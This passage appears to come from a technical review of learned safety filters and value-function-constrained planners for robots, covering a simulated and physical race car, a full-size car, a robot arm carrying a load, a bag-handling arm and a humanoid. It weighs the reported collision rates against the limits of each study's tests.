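Feng, Sahin and colleagues tested their gradient-free solver on a simulated race car, using a network with 16,390 inputs. Of these, 16,384 are the pixels of a 128 × 128 overhead image of the track. The other six are the steering angle, speed, turn rate, slip angle, time and a number that scales the disturbances. The dynamics have only eight state variables, including the disturbance scale, which never changes. On a given track, the car's position, heading and speed determine the whole image. The test therefore shows that the solver can handle image inputs, but not that it can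 solve a 16,000-dimensional reachability problem.

The solver trained on 20 tracks in about an hour. Its filter samples candidate commands, so it does not need slopes. It predicts the next state for each command under the learned disturbance and keeps the commands for which V − δ falls no faster than the chosen rate allows. It then picks the one closest to the nominal command. If none qualifies, the learned safety policy takes over.

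The nominal controller in simulation was a planner that was deliberately tuned poorly. In 50 trials of 40 seconds, the filtered car had no collisions on either the training tracks or three unseen ones. Without the filter, the collision rate was 56% on the training tracks and 48% on the unseen ones. The filtered car still averaged more than 9 m/s, close to its top speed of 10 m/s.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues trained the filter further on smaller tracks, then used it on a physical model car on a track not used in training. The car completed ten laps without a collision, while the unfiltered controller caused three collisions in its first lap. If each lap counts as an independent trial, ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% per lap at 95% confidence.

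The physical test was also easier than the simulation. The car drove at no more than 1.5 m/s, so it travelled at most 7.5 cm during the delay of about 50 ms, compared with 50 cm at 10 m/s. Below 1.5 m/s, the model uses simpler equations without tyre slip, so the test barely exercised the dynamics that make fast driving difficult. The onboard lidar drifted too much at higher speeds, so a motion-capture system supplied the car's position. A laptop generated the overhead images from a map made in a slow warm-up lap, so the network did not have to process camera images.

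Feng, Sahin and colleagues set δ with Lin and Bansal's sampling test. A guarantee from that test applies only to the simulated system and doesn't account for the physical car's delay, radio link or different steering controls. They allowed for these differences by setting the disturbance scale to 0.2. The ten laps support that choice but do not prove that it is sufficient.

*Boundary Sampling* describes a test at higher speed. A person drove a full-size car with electronic steering and a motor at each wheel around an oval course, while a blending filter corrected the steering and torque. The network used the model with eight state variables described earlier. The filter changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians and cut the torque by more than 1,200 Nm before turns. The car slowed from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the start of the turns and stayed on the course throughout.

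In a later simulation of one turn, the driver's own commands took the car off the course. This comparison relies on the same vehicle model as the filter, so it is weaker evidence than an unfiltered run. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or provide a certificate for the learned function. An accurate satellite positioning system and a known, empty course kept sensing errors small.

### A safety value inside the planner

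A filter corrects a plan only after a planner has made it. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the safety value V to the planning problem. The planner optimises a short sequence of commands, executes the first one and plans again. Each plan must avoid the obstacle and end in a state where V is high enough.

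If the model and the long-horizon V are exact, a plan that satisfies these constraints guarantees that another will exist in the next cycle. The robot can follow the rest of the old plan, and from its last state at least one more command keeps the system in the safe set. Wang and colleagues repeat this argument to prove that once the planner has a safe plan, it will have one in every later cycle, however short its planning horizon. They state that the proof does not cover their learned value function.

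In the tests, a Flexiv robot arm with limited motor torque carries a heavy load around an obstacle. The arm has seven joints and therefore 14 state variables. DeepReach learned V partly from labels based on approximate optimal trajectories. The table gives the share of trials without a collision. Each simulated result comes from 100 starting states.

| Test | Planner alone | Planner with blending filter | Planner with V constraint |
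|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 6 planning steps | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| Simulation, 8 steps | 70% | 83% | 81% |
| Simulation, 10 steps | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| Simulation, 12 steps | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| Simulation, 15 steps | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Physical arm, 12 steps | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

On the physical arm, the constraint succeeded in eight of ten trials and the filter in four. If the two methods were equally safe, a gap this large or larger would still occur about one time in six, so the result is weak evidence that the constraint is safer. In simulation, the filter was at least as safe at four of the five horizons, although the constraint kept the arm further from the obstacle on average at all five.

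The constraint failed in simulation mainly because the planner could not satisfy it. In 72 of the 83 failures, the planned end state violated the constraint before the arm hit the obstacle, even though the arm had been in the learned safe set until then. The learned V can change abruptly, which is hard for a gradient-based planner to handle. A higher threshold may not help, because it makes the constraint harder to satisfy and can destabilise the planner.

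The real load weighed 7.5 kg and the modelled one 6.8 kg. Wang and colleagues write that this difference did not affect performance, but they did not test a matching load, and two of the ten trials failed. The obstacle was virtual, so the arm did not have to detect it.

### Filters that learn from camera images

Some failures are hard to express as a distance. Nakamura and colleagues trained a robot arm not to spill sweets from an open bag, a task for which nobody has a usable state or equation of motion. Their filter uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change that state. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier trained on these labels replaces the target function l. Reinforcement learning then finds the value function from trajectories that the world model predicts.

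Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, where they could compare the results with a grid solution. The filter's only inputs were an image and the car's heading. It labelled about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe, and its policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 safe starting states. They trained a second world model on data without right turns, and its filter labelled states unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

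For the physical arm, the world model learned from 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 demonstrations in which the sweets spilled. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action will produce and switches to the safe policy if that state's value is 0.3 or less. A controller that had learned a bad grip spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

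The filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one kind, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags but the world model mispredicted their motion. They state that the filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfectly optimised value function would guarantee safety only within the world model's predictions.

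Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, applies the same approach to the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The filter corrects the commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turn rate, while the robot's own controller moves the joints. One version of the filter reads camera images, one reads lidar and one reads both. The version with both sensors had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions. Li tested the filters on the physical robot before and after training them further on trajectories recorded on it. The test obstacle was a bin with a radius of about 25 cm. The network ran on an external computer. The underlying theorem assumes an exact value function and known dynamics, so it does not cover errors in the learned world model or the delay between the robot and the computer.
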